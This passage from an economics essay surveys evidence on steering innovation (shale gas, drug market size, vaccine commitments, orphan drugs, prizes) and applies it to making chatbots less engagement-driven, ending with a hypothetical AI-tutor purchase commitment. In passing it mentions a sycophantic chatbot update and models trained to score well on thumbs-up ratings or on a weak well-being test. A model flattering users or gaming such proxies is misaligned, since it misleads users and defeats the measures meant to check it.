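China's contribution to solar is harder to isolate, since its factories grew by selling to markets that foreign subsidies had created. Much of its advantage also came from better and larger-scale manufacturing, which often doesn't show up in patents. Solar may also not be typical of Chinese industrial policy. Acemoglu cites work by Branstetter, Li and Ren, who found that recent Chinese industrial policy had not raised companies' productivity.

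Solar is the strongest example of steering, but one success among many subsidised technologies can't show how often steering works. The solar programmes also had a simple measure of progress, dollars per watt, and chatbots have no equivalent.

### The shale gas boom

Prices can also push research the other way. In the late 2000s, new drilling methods let American companies extract large amounts of gas from shale. The average US gas price fell from almost $9 per million British thermal units in 2008 to less than $3 in 2012. Because gas is expensive to ship, it became much cheaper in North America than elsewhere, so economists can compare regions.

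The shale gas boom initially reduced US carbon emissions because cheap gas replaced coal. But it also made renewable energy less profitable, and clean energy patents began to fall soon afterward. In *Climate Change, Directed Innovation, and Energy Transition* (2023), Acemoglu, Aghion, Barrage and Hémous use a model of directed technical change to weigh the two effects. They conclude that the boom could raise emissions in the long run by drawing research away from renewables. They also find that with a carbon tax and larger clean energy subsidies, the same boom could have left society better off.

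Cheap gas probably explains part of the American decline in clean patenting, but much less of the decline elsewhere. Clean patenting also fell in places where gas stayed expensive, so the patent record doesn't prove that gas caused the fall. Solar panel prices had also collapsed, several European countries had cut their subsidies, and the easier discoveries may have run out, as they seem to have done in the 1970s.

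The episode is still a warning for AI policy because a grant programme for less engagement-driven chatbots could lose its effect if, for example, advertising prices rose sharply and made engagement more profitable. A tax or rule on the harmful practice would protect these chatbots better than a fixed research budget.

### From fuel to chatbots

A carbon price rewards every tonne of emissions an invention saves, and officials can calculate emissions from the fuel a company burns. Minutes of chatbot use are a poor basis for a charge, so a regulator would probably have to set a pass mark on a test instead. The scrubber case suggests that if the law allowed a chatbot to endorse up to one in ten harmful plans, companies would have little reason to develop one that endorsed none. They might well compete to reach the pass mark while losing as few users as possible.

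The effect of a charge also depends on who pays it. A surcharge on chatbot users would repeat the insulation problem, because users would pay for design decisions that the company makes. Charging the company, or regulating the design, would affect the people who make those decisions.

Carbon rules can also drive production abroad. A steelmaker that faces an expensive permit at home can move to a country without a carbon price and ship the steel back. The EU gives free permits to industries it thinks might leave, and in 2026 it began applying a carbon charge to imports of steel, cement and some other goods. Fuel taxes are harder to escape because they apply where people drive. For this reason, Aghion and colleagues weighted fuel prices by each firm's markets, not by the location of its headquarters.

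A chatbot law that protects users in a given country would work like a fuel tax, since a company couldn't avoid it by moving its engineers. The company could still withdraw from the country or offer a safer version only there. Small markets also have little influence on global research. If a country that makes up 5 per cent of a carmaker's market raises its fuel price by half, the firm's average fuel price rises by about 2 per cent, and its clean patents by about the same. Enforcement is harder for software than for cars, which customs officers can stop. A small foreign developer can offer a companion app online without an office or assets in the country.

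Response times are the least certain part of the comparison. Popp's estimate implies that almost 40 per cent of the response to a change in energy prices comes more than five years later. In AI, the cost of an existing ability can fall more than a hundredfold in two years. AI companies can also change their products much faster than carmakers can. OpenAI, for example, began withdrawing its sycophantic update within days. A company could remove a reward for longer conversations in its next round of training, but developing an AI companion that helps lonely people make friends, and testing whether it works, would probably take years, as new energy technologies do.

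Economists will also need a measure of the response other than patents, because a company that gives less weight to thumbs-up ratings changes the direction of its product but is unlikely to patent the change. A better method would follow Knittel's approach to cars, running the same tests on each new version of a chatbot and recording how the company used its technical progress. If a law applied only above a certain number of users, researchers could also compare companies above and below that threshold, as Calel and Dechezleprêtre did. But there are only a few large chatbot makers, so researchers would have far fewer matches than the 3,428 in that study.

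## Market size, patents and the direction of drug research

Economists studying drug research can count more than patents. Databases list the clinical trials in which companies test drugs on people, and regulators record the date of every approval. Each disease is also roughly its own market, since a contraceptive can't replace an antibiotic. Researchers can therefore see whether effort moves between diseases when money does.

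A link between revenue and drug research is hard to interpret, because higher revenue could attract research, but a good new drug also creates its own sales. Populations age and governments extend insurance, however, for reasons that have little to do with laboratory science. If research then shifts toward the diseases that have become more profitable to treat, the prospect of higher profits probably caused the shift.

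### An ageing population

Acemoglu and Linn (2004), in *Market Size in Innovation*, used the American baby boom to test how market size affects drug innovation. As the boomers reached middle age, the market for drugs used mostly by the young shrank and the market for drugs used by the middle-aged grew. They divided prescription drugs into 33 categories and used a household survey to calculate the share of income each age group spent on each category. They then held those shares fixed and let only the population's age and income change, so that their measure of "potential" market size would not rise when new drugs attracted more customers.

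Between 1970 and 2000, a 1 per cent larger potential market was associated with about 4 per cent more new drugs, excluding generics. The figure was 3.5 per cent for drugs with an active ingredient new to the United States, which are the more radical inventions. The number of these drugs seemed to depend more on the size of the market five years later than on its size at the time, which suggests that companies planned ahead for the ageing population.

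The estimate depends heavily on antibiotics. Without them, it falls from 3.8 to 1.7 per cent and is no longer statistically significant. Weighting every category equally instead of by spending lowers the estimate by a similar amount, although the result for new active ingredients still holds.

These figures describe how companies divide their research among diseases, which is what matters for steering. When Acemoglu and Linn removed their adjustment for changes common to all categories, so that growth in the whole drug market counted too, the response dropped to about 0.2 per cent. Many things changed over those thirty years, so this figure doesn't isolate the effect on total research. But it fits the idea that money moves research between diseases more easily than it increases the total.

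### A much smaller estimate

Dubois, de Mouzon and colleagues (2014), in *Market Size and Pharmaceutical Innovation*, found a far weaker response. They used sales data from 14 countries for 1997 to 2007 to estimate the lifetime revenue of drugs patented in each four-year period since 1977. To exclude revenue that good drugs had created for themselves, they used only the part of this revenue that they could predict from population, national income and deaths from each disease.

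Across all drug classes together, 1 per cent more revenue was associated with 0.10 per cent more drugs with new active ingredients. When the researchers let the response differ between classes, the average was 0.23 per cent, the figure they emphasise. At that rate, doubling the revenue available for a disease would produce only 17 per cent more new drugs.

They also calculated that one additional drug required about $2.5 billion in lifetime revenue, equivalent to $203 million a year for 20 years. This estimate is plausible. Developing a drug cost $800 million to $1 billion, including failures, and manufacturing and marketing use up roughly half of its revenue, so a company would need $1.6 billion to $2 billion to break even.

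Much of the gap between 4 and 0.23 comes from how each team defines market size. Using a survey of doctors, Acemoglu and Linn found that when ageing raised the potential market for a category by 1 per cent, actual use of its drugs rose by about 4 per cent. People were also taking more of these drugs at any given age, perhaps partly because better ones had appeared. The number of new drugs therefore rises by about 1 per cent for each 1 per cent rise in actual use. This estimate is rough, because the 95 per cent confidence interval for the 4 per cent rise in use runs from about 0.9 to 7.2.

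The elasticity of 4 is measured with respect to potential market size. Dubois and colleagues object that an elasticity this high would mean that drugs get cheaper to invent as companies invent more of them, which does not match the industry's experience. Their objection would be right only if the elasticity were measured with respect to revenue.

That still leaves a gap between 1 and 0.23. The larger figure comes from the United States, where drug prices and profit margins are higher than in most of the other 13 countries. The smaller one includes more recent years, when new drugs had become harder to find. It also omits any class and period in which no new drug appeared, though the statistical method is meant to correct for this.

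Competition can't fully explain the low figure. In Dubois and colleagues' model, four times as many patients support only twice as many drugs, because each new drug forces prices down. But revenue already reflects those lower prices, so the number of new drugs would rise in proportion to revenue if the cost of developing each one were constant. An elasticity below 1 means the development cost per drug rises as the market grows. Companies may be spending more to outdo their rivals, or the easier discoveries may have run out, as Popp suspected in energy. The data can't distinguish between these explanations.

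A government trying to redirect research by enlarging a market should probably plan on the lower figures. Most of the earlier estimates that Dubois and colleagues review are near 0.5, so doubling the market for a kind of product would lead to roughly 40 per cent more new ones. The response could be larger for chatbots, since a company can adapt an existing model for much less than $800 million, though nobody has measured that response.

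### Vaccines and drug insurance

Ageing is slow, and no government chose it. Finkelstein, in *Static and Dynamic Effects of Health Policy* (2004), studied three sudden changes in US policy that made vaccines against six diseases or groups of diseases more profitable:

- In 1986 Congress set up a fund to compensate people injured by certain childhood vaccines, which protected the manufacturers from many lawsuits.
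- In 1991 federal health officials recommended that all infants receive the hepatitis B vaccine.
- In 1993 Medicare, the public insurance programme for older and disabled Americans, began to cover flu vaccination in full.

All three policies aimed to get more people vaccinated with existing vaccines. Finkelstein compared trials of new vaccines for the affected diseases with trials for up to 26 others. Before the policies, each affected disease had about 0.5 new trials a year, and the policies added 1.2 to 1.3 more on average. The increase began about a year after each policy and lasted until the data ended in 1999. Approvals of new vaccines also rose, but only after seven years. Trials of measles and polio vaccines, however, hardly changed.

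Companies spent little on extra research relative to the revenue they could expect to gain. The hepatitis B and flu policies raised expected revenue by an average of $308 million a year per disease. At $16.2 million per trial, 1.2 extra trials cost about $19 million, or 6 cents of research for each extra dollar of expected revenue. Finkelstein estimates that most of the extra research only helped companies take sales from each other, though in one case its benefits were larger than those of the extra vaccinations.

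She found no clear effect on animal testing or patents, the earlier stages of research. Her data on those stages were poorer, so she may have missed a modest effect. But a larger market may mainly encourage companies to finish and test ideas they already have. If AI works the same way, a guaranteed buyer for chatbots that don't flatter would get existing methods into products, but developing new methods might still require grants.

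In 2003 Congress made a larger change by passing Medicare Part D, which extended Medicare to most prescriptions that patients fill at a pharmacy. Blume-Kohout and Sood (2008), in *The Impact of Medicare Part D on Pharmaceutical R&D*, grouped drugs into 27 classes and calculated the share of each class that Medicare patients used. Trials grew fastest in the classes those patients used most, which is consistent with the law redirecting research. In a class with the average Medicare share of 42 per cent, about 40 per cent more drugs entered trials than expected from earlier trends.

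The law is more likely to have been the cause because the effect was weaker for cancer and lung drugs, many of which Medicare already covered. The timing also fits, since the increase began in 2004, soon after the law passed but before coverage started, as it should have if companies were looking ahead. Late-stage trials fell below trend in classes where Medicare patients filled a fifth of prescriptions or fewer, so some of the growth may have come from companies shifting trials away from drugs for younger people. Finkelstein, by contrast, saw no sign that the vaccine policies had drawn trials away from other diseases.

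Dubois and colleagues cite a later version of the Medicare study, which estimates an elasticity of 2.8 for early-stage trials. That is many times their own estimate for finished drugs, but most drugs that enter trials never reach patients.

More trials don't necessarily mean more useful drugs either. In *Pharmaceutical Profits and the Social Value of Innovation*, Dranove, Garthwaite and Hermosilla (2014) studied biotechnology products after the same law and found that most of the increase was in drugs for diseases that already had several treatments. Extra demand doesn't always lead to more trials. There was no detectable change when the Affordable Care Act extended Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes.

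### How patents discourage long trials

Policy can also redirect research unintentionally. A US patent usually lasts 20 years from when a company files for it, not from when the drug goes on sale, so a long trial uses up years of protection from competitors.

Budish, Roin and Williams (2015), in *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?*, give two prostate cancer trials as an example. The first tested a drug for men whose cancer had spread. It took three years, because these patients survive only a short time and researchers can soon see whether a drug extends their lives. The second tested a treatment for early-stage cancer and took 18 years. A 20-year patent filed on the day each trial began would have left 17 years of protected sales for the first treatment and two for the second. A company paid for the shorter trial, and the National Cancer Institute, a public body, paid for the longer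 one.

The same pattern appears across all the cancer trials that Budish and colleagues counted from 1973 to 2011.

| Patients | Share alive after five years | Trials |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer has returned after treatment | Low, but not recorded | 17,679 |
| Cancer has spread to distant organs | About 10% | 11,923 |
| Cancer has spread nearby | About 50% | 10,404 |
| Cancer has not spread | About 70% | 6,083 |
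| No cancer yet (prevention) | Not applicable | 523 |

Budish and colleagues compared individual cancers at each stage and found 8.7 per cent fewer trials for every 10-percentage-point increase in the survival rate. The gap remained when they adjusted for the number of patients. But early-stage cancers might offer scientists fewer promising ideas, so they looked for a group of cancers where long survival didn't require long trials.

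The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether a drug can go on sale, often accepts blood counts and bone marrow tests as evidence that a drug for leukaemia or another blood cancer works. Researchers can measure these early indicators, known as surrogate endpoints, long before they could count deaths. Blood cancers had 112 per cent more trials than other cancers with similar survival, and those with longer survival did not have fewer trials, as they did among other cancers. Where patients die quickly and an early indicator saves little time, blood cancers had no more trials than other cancers. This makes it less likely that blood cancers have more trials overall just because they are easier to study.

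A public funder would also prefer quick results, other things being equal, so the shortage of long trials isn't a distortion in itself. However, long delays deter private companies more than public funders. Only about half of the trials listed a sponsor, which weakens this comparison, but the history of cancer prevention drugs is also consistent with it. All six that the FDA had approved relied on either early indicators or publicly funded trials.

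Budish and colleagues estimate that these delays cost Americans diagnosed with cancer in 2003 about 890,000 years of life. If each year of life is valued at $100,000, the loss is $89 billion. They assume that early indicators would have the same effect for other cancers as they did for blood cancers, but good indicators may not exist for all of them.

Patent terms start before a drug goes on sale, which adds to the bias toward treatment over prevention that Acemoglu estimated from markups. One remedy is to start the protection when the drug goes on sale, as Congress partly did in 2010 by giving some biological drugs 12 years from approval. That wouldn't address managers' impatience for profits, the other explanation Budish and colleagues offer. They can't say whether patent timing or impatience matters more.

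Patents matter much less to chatbot makers than to drug companies, but both face the problem of slow evidence. A company can measure in a few days whether a new version makes people send more messages. Finding out whether it leaves them with fewer friends may take years, so product teams will tend to improve what they can measure quickly. A short test that reliably predicted users' well-being a year later could help them improve well-being too, much as blood counts allowed drug companies to test leukaemia treatments faster.

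Someone would first have to show that the test predicts well-being, which requires the long study that companies avoid. Public money would be well spent on that study, because every company could use the result. A test that predicts well-being poorly could be worse than none, because companies would train their models to score well on it, as OpenAI did with thumbs-up ratings.

### The Orphan Drug Act

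Congress passed the Orphan Drug Act in 1983 to draw research toward rare diseases, which few companies found profitable to treat. A drug generally qualifies if it treats a condition that affects fewer than 200,000 Americans. Its maker receives a tax credit for part of the cost of trials (a push policy) and seven years of protection from competing versions of the same drug for that condition (a pull policy). Unlike a patent, this protection starts at approval, so a long trial doesn't shorten it.

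The law seems to have worked, at least for some diseases. Acemoglu and Linn cite research by Lichtenberg and Waldfogel, who found that deaths among people with rare diseases fell relative to other deaths after the law passed. The economist Wesley Yin reported in 2008 that it produced a lasting increase in trials for the more common of the rare diseases, but only a temporary increase for the rarest. A tax credit lowers the cost of a trial without increasing the number of patients who might buy the drug.

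Companies also found ways to make common diseases count as rare. In a second study, in 2009, Yin found that about half of the research response to the law went to small subgroups of patients with common diseases. Some of these subgroups are medically distinct. A drug that attacks one mutation may help only a few thousand people with lung cancer, and it would be perverse to deny it support because lung cancer is common. But a company can choose a subgroup just because it is small enough to qualify. Since 2013, FDA rules have required companies to show that some property of the drug, such as its toxicity, makes it unsuitable for everyone else with the disease.

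A fixed threshold can also fail without redefinition. In March 2020 Gilead obtained orphan status for remdesivir as a treatment for Covid-19, because the United States still had fewer than 200,000 cases, but gave it up within days after public criticism. In 2017 Kaiser Health News counted more than 70 orphan drugs that the FDA had first approved for mass-market use, including the cholesterol drug Crestor. New research on an old drug can be valuable, but a company that already sells the drug widely needs less encouragement to do it.

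Any subsidy for "less engagement-driven" AI would face the same problem in deciding which products qualify. If the government subsidised tutoring chatbots but not companions, a company could add a few maths lessons to its companion and call it a tutor. The funder could follow the FDA's example and ask what prevents people from using the product as a companion, instead of relying on the maker's description.

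### Priority review vouchers

In 2007 Congress created a reward for developing drugs against neglected tropical diseases, at little cost to the government. A company that wins approval for such a drug receives a voucher for faster FDA review of a different drug, with a target of about six months instead of ten. Four extra months of sales are worth a lot for a popular drug. The company can also sell the voucher, and early ones sold for between $67.5 million and $350 million. Congress later added similar vouchers for drugs that treat rare childhood diseases and for treatments against threats such as smallpox.

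Some of the first vouchers rewarded work that companies had finished long before. Novartis received one in 2009 for Coartem, a malaria drug that many other countries already used. Knight Therapeutics received another in 2014 for miltefosine, a treatment for the parasitic disease leishmaniasis that India had approved in 2002, and sold the voucher to Gilead for $125 million. US approval made the drugs available to American patients, but most people with these diseases live elsewhere. In 2017 Congress began requiring new clinical research for tropical disease vouchers.

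The evidence that vouchers change the direction of research is weak. Hwang, Bourgeois and Kesselheim reported in 2019 that the childhood-disease vouchers had not changed the rate at which new drugs entered trials, although more drugs moved from the first stage of testing to the second. The US Government Accountability Office interviewed seven companies for a 2020 report. All seven said vouchers had influenced their decisions, but only one called the voucher pivotal, and companies have a reason to praise a reward they benefit from.

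A voucher's value also depends on the drug its buyer wants to sell, so a voucher awarded for a minor improvement can sell for as much as one awarded for a cure. A similar reward for AI would need to pay for improvement measured from a fixed starting date. Otherwise, a bonus for chatbots without advertising, for example, would pay Anthropic for something it already does.

### What approval before sale adds

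Vouchers and orphan protection at least reward drugs that the FDA has approved. A company can't sell a new drug in the United States until the FDA accepts evidence that it is safe and effective. So when Medicare began paying for more prescriptions, companies could generally collect the extra money only with drugs that met this standard, and Medicare didn't have to judge the science itself.

A company can release a companion chatbot without showing that it helps. An app that claims to treat depression may need FDA clearance as a medical device, but one that only offers friendship doesn't. A larger market for "healthy" chatbots could therefore reward whoever advertises them best. Insurers, schools and charities that want to pay for better products would each have to run their own tests or trust the maker's.

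FDA approval sets a minimum standard, which a drug can meet without being much of an advance. The lung cancer drug Avastin, for instance, raised patients' average survival from 10.3 months to 12.3. Approval is also slow and expensive, which is harder on small companies than large ones. It would be awkward to apply to AI because a pill's ingredients stay the same from year to year, while the chatbot described in *CharacterFlywheel* went through fifteen versions. A regulator could require a full trial for the first version and a shorter set of tests for each update, but that again depends on early indicators that people can trust.

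Without such a regulator, safety depends more on lawsuits. Philipson, Sun and Goldman argue in *The Effects of Product Liability Exemption in the Presence of the FDA* that protecting drug makers from lawsuits could be efficient for activities the FDA already regulates, but that weaker liability may do harm where no such regulator exists. The vaccine fund of 1986 fits this argument because it protected companies whose products had passed government review. An AI company that asked for the same protection for an untested companion chatbot would have a much weaker case.

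## Prizes and advance purchase commitments

Most chatbots can go on sale without a regulator's approval, so a government that wants to pay for better ones has to write the standard itself. It can then offer a prize or an advance market commitment to companies that meet it.

A prize is a fixed sum for the first or best entry, and the winner can collect it without selling the product. An advance market commitment pays for each unit ordered, so a company earns more as more people receive the product. In either case the developer pays for the research and loses that money if the project fails, so the reward has to cover the risk of failure as well as the cost of the research. If an attempt costs $10 million and one in five succeeds, a company needs to expect at least $50 million from success before it will try. Even a company with a good idea can't enter unless it can raise the $10 million.

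The funder has to describe a good product before anyone has built one. It also has to convince companies that it will pay them. Once a company has spent money on research and factories, a buyer can push the price down and the company has little choice but to accept. Economists call this the hold-up problem. *Designing Advance Market Commitments for New Vaccines* (Kremer, Levin and Snyder, 2022) treats the commitment as a solution to hold-up, because the funder fixes the subsidy before the company invests. It finds that the best terms depend heavily on how close the product is to being ready.

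An earlier paper, *Advance Market Commitments* (Kremer, Levin and Snyder, 2020), explains why. If a vaccine is many years away, the money has to encourage research, and the donor knows much less than the scientists about whether a vaccine will work. Having the receiving countries pay a small part of the price helps, because they won't pay for a vaccine that meets the technical conditions but nobody wants. If the vaccine is nearly ready, the main problem is getting companies to build big enough factories.

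### The pneumococcal vaccine commitment

In 2007, the World Health Organization estimated that pneumococcus, a bacterium that causes pneumonia and meningitis, killed more than 700,000 young children a year in developing countries. That year, five governments and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion to an advance market commitment for vaccines against it. Gavi, an alliance that buys vaccines for lower-income countries, launched the scheme in 2009. To make the promise credible, the World Bank held the donors' money on its own balance sheet and an independent committee decided which vaccines qualified.

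Each company that joined promised to supply a set number of doses a year for ten years, at no more than $3.50 a dose. Gavi and the receiving countries paid this price. The donors' fund paid another $3.50 for each early dose, which brought the starting price to $7. Each company's share of the fund matched the share it promised to supply of the 200 million doses Gavi expected to need each year.

In March 2010 GSK and Pfizer each promised to supply 30 million doses a year, according to Gavi's *1st supply agreements*. That was 15 per cent of the expected need, so each company qualified for 15 per cent of the fund, or $225 million. This is enough to pay a top-up of $3.50 a dose on about 64 million doses. The table shows what such a contract was worth on its original terms.

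| | Doses | Price per dose | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the top-up | 64 million | $7.00 | $450 million |
| Without the top-up | 236 million | $3.50 | $825 million |
| Whole contract | 300 million | $4.25 on average | $1,275 million |

A company delivering 30 million doses a year would collect the whole top-up in a little over two years. It could recover much of the cost of a new factory early, but would then have to keep selling at the lower price.

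Linking the money to promised supply gives suppliers more reason to build large factories than a simple subsidy per dose would. If the fund had paid $3.50 on every dose until it ran out, it would have covered about 429 million doses. A single supplier with a factory making 30 million doses a year could have collected the whole $1.5 billion in about 14 years. A factory making 200 million a year would have earned the same amount in about two years, so the supplier's only reward for building it would have been faster payment.

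The suppliers still carried much of the risk that countries would order too little, because the standard contract guaranteed purchases of only 20, 15 and 10 per cent in the first three years. In 2013 Gavi guaranteed payment for 80 per cent of the doses Pfizer was contracted to supply through 2015. In return Pfizer cut its price to $3.40 and then $3.30, including on doses still due under its older contracts.

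### Did it create a vaccine?

By the end of 2019, Gavi had helped to immunise more than 215 million children against pneumococcal disease. Coverage in the countries it supported reached 49 per cent that year, just above the world average of 48 per cent. Poor countries had often waited up to 15 years for vaccines as complex as the pneumococcal one. According to Secure PCV Collaborators' *Historic Milestone*, 71 per cent of the world's infants received all three doses in 2025, and coverage in India reached 97 per cent.

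Kremer and colleagues report an estimate that the vaccine saved 700,000 lives. At the programme's starting prices, preventing the loss of one year of healthy life cost $83. They credit these results to the vaccine rather than the commitment, because nobody knows when poor countries would have received the vaccine without it. Gavi also spent $3.3 billion of its own on pneumococcal vaccines between 2009 and 2020, so the donors' fund paid for well under half of the programme.

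To estimate the commitment's effect, Kremer and colleagues compared the pneumococcal vaccine with the rotavirus vaccine, which Gavi bought over a similar period without an advance market commitment. Pneumococcal coverage in Gavi's countries caught up with the world average almost five years sooner than rotavirus coverage did. At the slower rotavirus pace, 67 million fewer infants would have received the pneumococcal vaccine. But the comparison covers only two vaccines, and Gavi's *Pneumococcal AMC outcomes and impact evaluation* found that several other programmes and a strong recommendation from the World Health Organization also helped. Kremer, Levin and Snyder had served on the expert group that helped design the scheme.

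The medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF) thinks the donors chose the wrong target. In its *Analysis and Critique of the Advance Market Commitment (AMC)* (2020), MSF points out that a pneumococcal vaccine had been on sale since 2000 and that poor countries lacked it because of its price. By its count, 82 per cent of the fund went to Pfizer and GSK, whose vaccines were close to market when the scheme began. The first maker from a developing country, the Serum Institute of India, joined only in 2020, with a 5 per cent share.

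The evidence supports MSF on research. Gavi's final evaluation, based partly on interviews with 71 experts, found no evidence that the commitment had sped up the development of new vaccines. The commitment did encourage companies to put several doses in one vial, which lowered the cost per dose and made supply easier to expand. Kremer and colleagues also call the vaccine a "technologically close" target, so the two sides disagree more about whether the commitment cost too much than about what it achieved.

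MSF argues that the designers knew too little about manufacturing costs and set the price too high. Kremer and colleagues reply that offering too little is the worse mistake, because companies might refuse and children would go without the vaccine. In one of their calculations, $3.50 is a better offer than $2 even if there is only a 4 per cent chance that the companies would refuse the lower price. They say this figure depends heavily on what else the donors could do with the savings. They also concede that at least one company would probably have accepted less, since both kept supplying when the price fell to $2.90. The Serum Institute charged $2 from 2020 and now offers the vaccine for $1.55.

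Even the expansion in supply was uneven. MSF reports shortages of up to 29 million doses between 2012 and 2014, which delayed the vaccine in 23 countries. GSK and Pfizer had built enough capacity for their contracts, but Gavi's first demand forecasts were too low.

The pneumococcal vaccine scheme helped to solve a problem with factory capacity that chatbots mostly don't have. Once a developer has a good AI tutor, it can serve another million pupils by renting more computers. A commitment for AI would have to encourage better design, and the vaccine scheme provides little evidence that it could.

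### Covid-19 vaccines

In 2020 the United States agreed to buy 100 million doses of a Covid-19 vaccine that Pfizer was still developing. It would pay $1.95 billion, but only if the FDA authorised the vaccine. The other supply contracts under Operation Warp Speed, the US programme to develop Covid-19 vaccines quickly, paid for doses whether or not the FDA accepted them, according to NPR's *Pfizer's Coronavirus Vaccine Supply Contract Excludes Many Taxpayer Protections*. Those contracts let companies start manufacturing before their trials had finished, with taxpayers bearing the loss if a vaccine failed.

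*Rethinking Innovation in Drugs* describes how Moderna received nearly $1 billion for research and a deal worth up to $1.5 billion for its first 100 million doses. Together that comes to about $25 a dose, compared with Pfizer's $19.50. The gap is a poor measure of the price of risk, since the research also helped with later doses. Both vaccines worked, and the FDA authorised them in December 2020.

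Pfizer carried more of the risk and kept more control. Its contract gave the government no right to Pfizer's data and no right to "march in" and license the vaccine to another manufacturer if Pfizer failed to offer it on reasonable terms. A government that agreed to pay for an AI product only if it met a standard might be offered similar terms, but it would need access to usage records and training methods to check that the product still met the standard.

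The speed of these vaccines is weak evidence for the effect of advance purchases, though it is the best-known argument for them. Companies would have expected large sales anyway, because governments everywhere urgently wanted a vaccine. Decades of public research had also made the vaccines easier to develop. Even with billions of dollars available, doses arrived late. Pfizer and Moderna were contracted to deliver 55 million doses by the end of 2020, Michigan Public (2021) reported, and the programme's chief scientist, Moncef Slaoui, blamed the delay on the ordinary difficulties of making vaccines.

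### Antibiotics and payment without use

Bacteria become resistant to widely used antibiotics, so a new one is most valuable if doctors save it for infections that older drugs can't treat. But a company paid for each pack earns less when doctors hold back. The UK instead pays a fixed annual fee, however much of the drug doctors prescribe. A government that wants a useful chatbot without rewarding its maker for extra use has much the same problem.

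The health service and NICE, the body that assesses medicines for it, tested the idea on two antibiotics, with contracts from July 2022. Both drugs were already on sale, so NICE's pilot can't show that the payments encourage new research. In the larger scheme that followed, a panel of experts scores each drug. NHS England's *Antimicrobial products subscription model* sets the fees for England:

- £20 million a year for a drug with at least 80 per cent of the maximum score
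- £15 million for 70 to 79 per cent
- £10 million for 60 to 69 per cent
- £5 million for 50 to 59 per cent

Companies must also guarantee supply and stop paying their sales staff according to how much of the drug they sell.

The scoring allows for several kinds of benefit, but a single percentage point at the edge of a band can change the fee by £5 million a year. A drug in the top band could earn £300 million over 15 years, but the first contract lasts only three years and guarantees at most £60 million. The health service can then decline to extend the contract, and it can end a contract early if it decides the drug is no longer worth the fee. These fees would cover only part of the cost of developing a drug, so a company would need similar offers from other countries.

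The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Expanded ‘subscription model’ for new antibiotics to be funded with £100m* gives the annual budget as £100 million, enough for five drugs in the top band. NHS England (2024) said in its tender that contracts would begin on 1 April 2026. They will now start in 2027, according to a government report of 4 December 2026 described in *Antimicrobial subscription model to start in 2027* (Marshall, 2026). A large drug company can survive such a delay, but a small AI developer waiting for its first payment could run out of money.

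### Paying for carbon removal

The donors in these health schemes were mostly governments, but companies funded Frontier, a commitment to buy carbon removal. It began in 2022 with $925 million from Stripe, Alphabet, Shopify, Meta and McKinsey. Under its larger contracts, Frontier pays companies once they have removed carbon dioxide from the air and stored it. It also pays small amounts in advance to younger companies, which often need money to build their first plant.

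In 2023 Frontier agreed to pay Charm Industrial $53 million to remove 112,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide by 2030, or about $473 a tonne. Charm turns plant waste into an oil and injects it underground. Frontier looks for methods that could eventually cost less than $100 a tonne, so it is paying a high price now in the hope that the price will fall. By 2025 its suppliers had delivered only a small fraction of the tonnes they had promised, with most due later in the decade. The contracts have given young companies customers, but it is too early to know whether they will lower the cost.

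A tonne of stored carbon is a simpler goal than a good chatbot, though some methods of storing it make it harder to measure than others. Charm can weigh the oil it injects, but a company that spreads crushed rock on fields, where the rock slowly reacts with carbon dioxide, has to estimate the carbon stored from soil and water samples. Frontier can pay both by the tonne only because scientists have found ways to make the estimates comparable.

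### The record of prizes

In 1714 the British Parliament offered £20,000 for a way to find a ship's longitude to within half a degree. The clockmaker John Harrison built a watch that did better than this on a voyage to Barbados in 1764. But the law also required the method to be "practicable and useful", and this vaguer condition gave the officials in charge a reason to delay, because they doubted that other clockmakers could copy the watch. Harrison received half the money in 1765, after explaining how the watch worked, and got a final payment from Parliament only in 1773, when he was 80.

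The best statistical evidence on prizes comes from *Inducement Prizes and Innovation* (Brunt, Lerner and Nicholas, 2012), a study of the farm machinery competitions that the Royal Agricultural Society of England held between 1839 and 1939. Prizes attracted many more entries, and the quality of patents improved in the same fields. Medals had a larger effect than money, perhaps because they helped sell the winning machines.

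The evidence suggests that the prizes led to additional invention. For part of the period, the society rotated its prize categories on a fixed schedule, so it held a plough contest whether or not ploughs were advancing quickly. The effect on patents was especially clear in those years, which makes it less likely that the prizes only seemed to work because the organisers chose fields where inventors were already busy. Brunt and colleagues also found that inventors moving over from other work could not explain the increase.

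The economic historian Zorina Khan is much more critical. In *Inventing Prizes* (2015) she argues that famous cases, including the longitude prize, do not support modern advocates' claims about them. Judges were often inconsistent, and social connections could matter more than the value of an invention. Members of the Royal Society of Arts, which had awarded prizes since the 1750s, came to believe that the prizes had done little for industry.

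These findings are compatible. The agricultural society's judges could test rival machines in the same field, which left less room for favouritism than having a committee judge an invention's general merit. If that explains the difference, prizes should suit AI best where a test gives a clear result.

DARPA, the US military's research agency, had such a test in its AI Cyber Challenge, a two-year competition to build AI systems that find and repair security flaws in software. The organisers planted flaws in real programs, so they knew what the systems should find. In the final round, in August 2025, seven teams' systems together found 54 of the planted flaws and repaired 43. They also found 18 flaws that the organisers had not planted. The average task cost about $152. The teams agreed to release their systems as open-source software.

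The prizes came to $29.5 million. About a quarter of this worked like a grant, because $7 million went to seven small companies before the competition to help them take part. Another $14 million went to the seven teams that reached the final, and the top three shared the remaining $8.5 million. The result proves that the winning systems worked, but it doesn't prove that the prize sped up their development, because DARPA had no comparison group and companies were already developing similar tools.

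Even a precise test may not measure what a company needs. In 2006 Netflix offered $1 million for a 10 per cent improvement in predicting how its customers would rate films. A team won in 2009, but Netflix never used the full winning system because the extra accuracy didn't justify the engineering work. By then it was also moving from posting DVDs to streaming, which gave it other ways to learn what people liked.

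### A purchase commitment for an AI tutor

Suppose several US states and a foundation want an AI maths tutor for twelve-year-olds that helps them learn without trying to keep them online. They could make the following offer, with figures invented for illustration:

- The states and the foundation put $60 million in an account that an independent trustee controls.
- An evaluator recruits 100 schools and chooses half of them at random to use the tutor for a year. All the pupils then take an unseen maths exam without AI.
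- The tutor passes if pupils in its schools score at least 0.15 standard deviations higher and use it for no more than 60 minutes a week on average.
- The trustee pays the developer $20 a year for each pupil enrolled, for up to a million pupils over three years. Schools add $2 of their own. After that, the developer must offer the tutor at $5 a pupil for five more years.

As in the antibiotic scheme, the developer earns the same whether a pupil uses the tutor for ten minutes or ten hours. The later price limit comes from the vaccine scheme. The $2 discourages schools from ordering a tutor they don't want.

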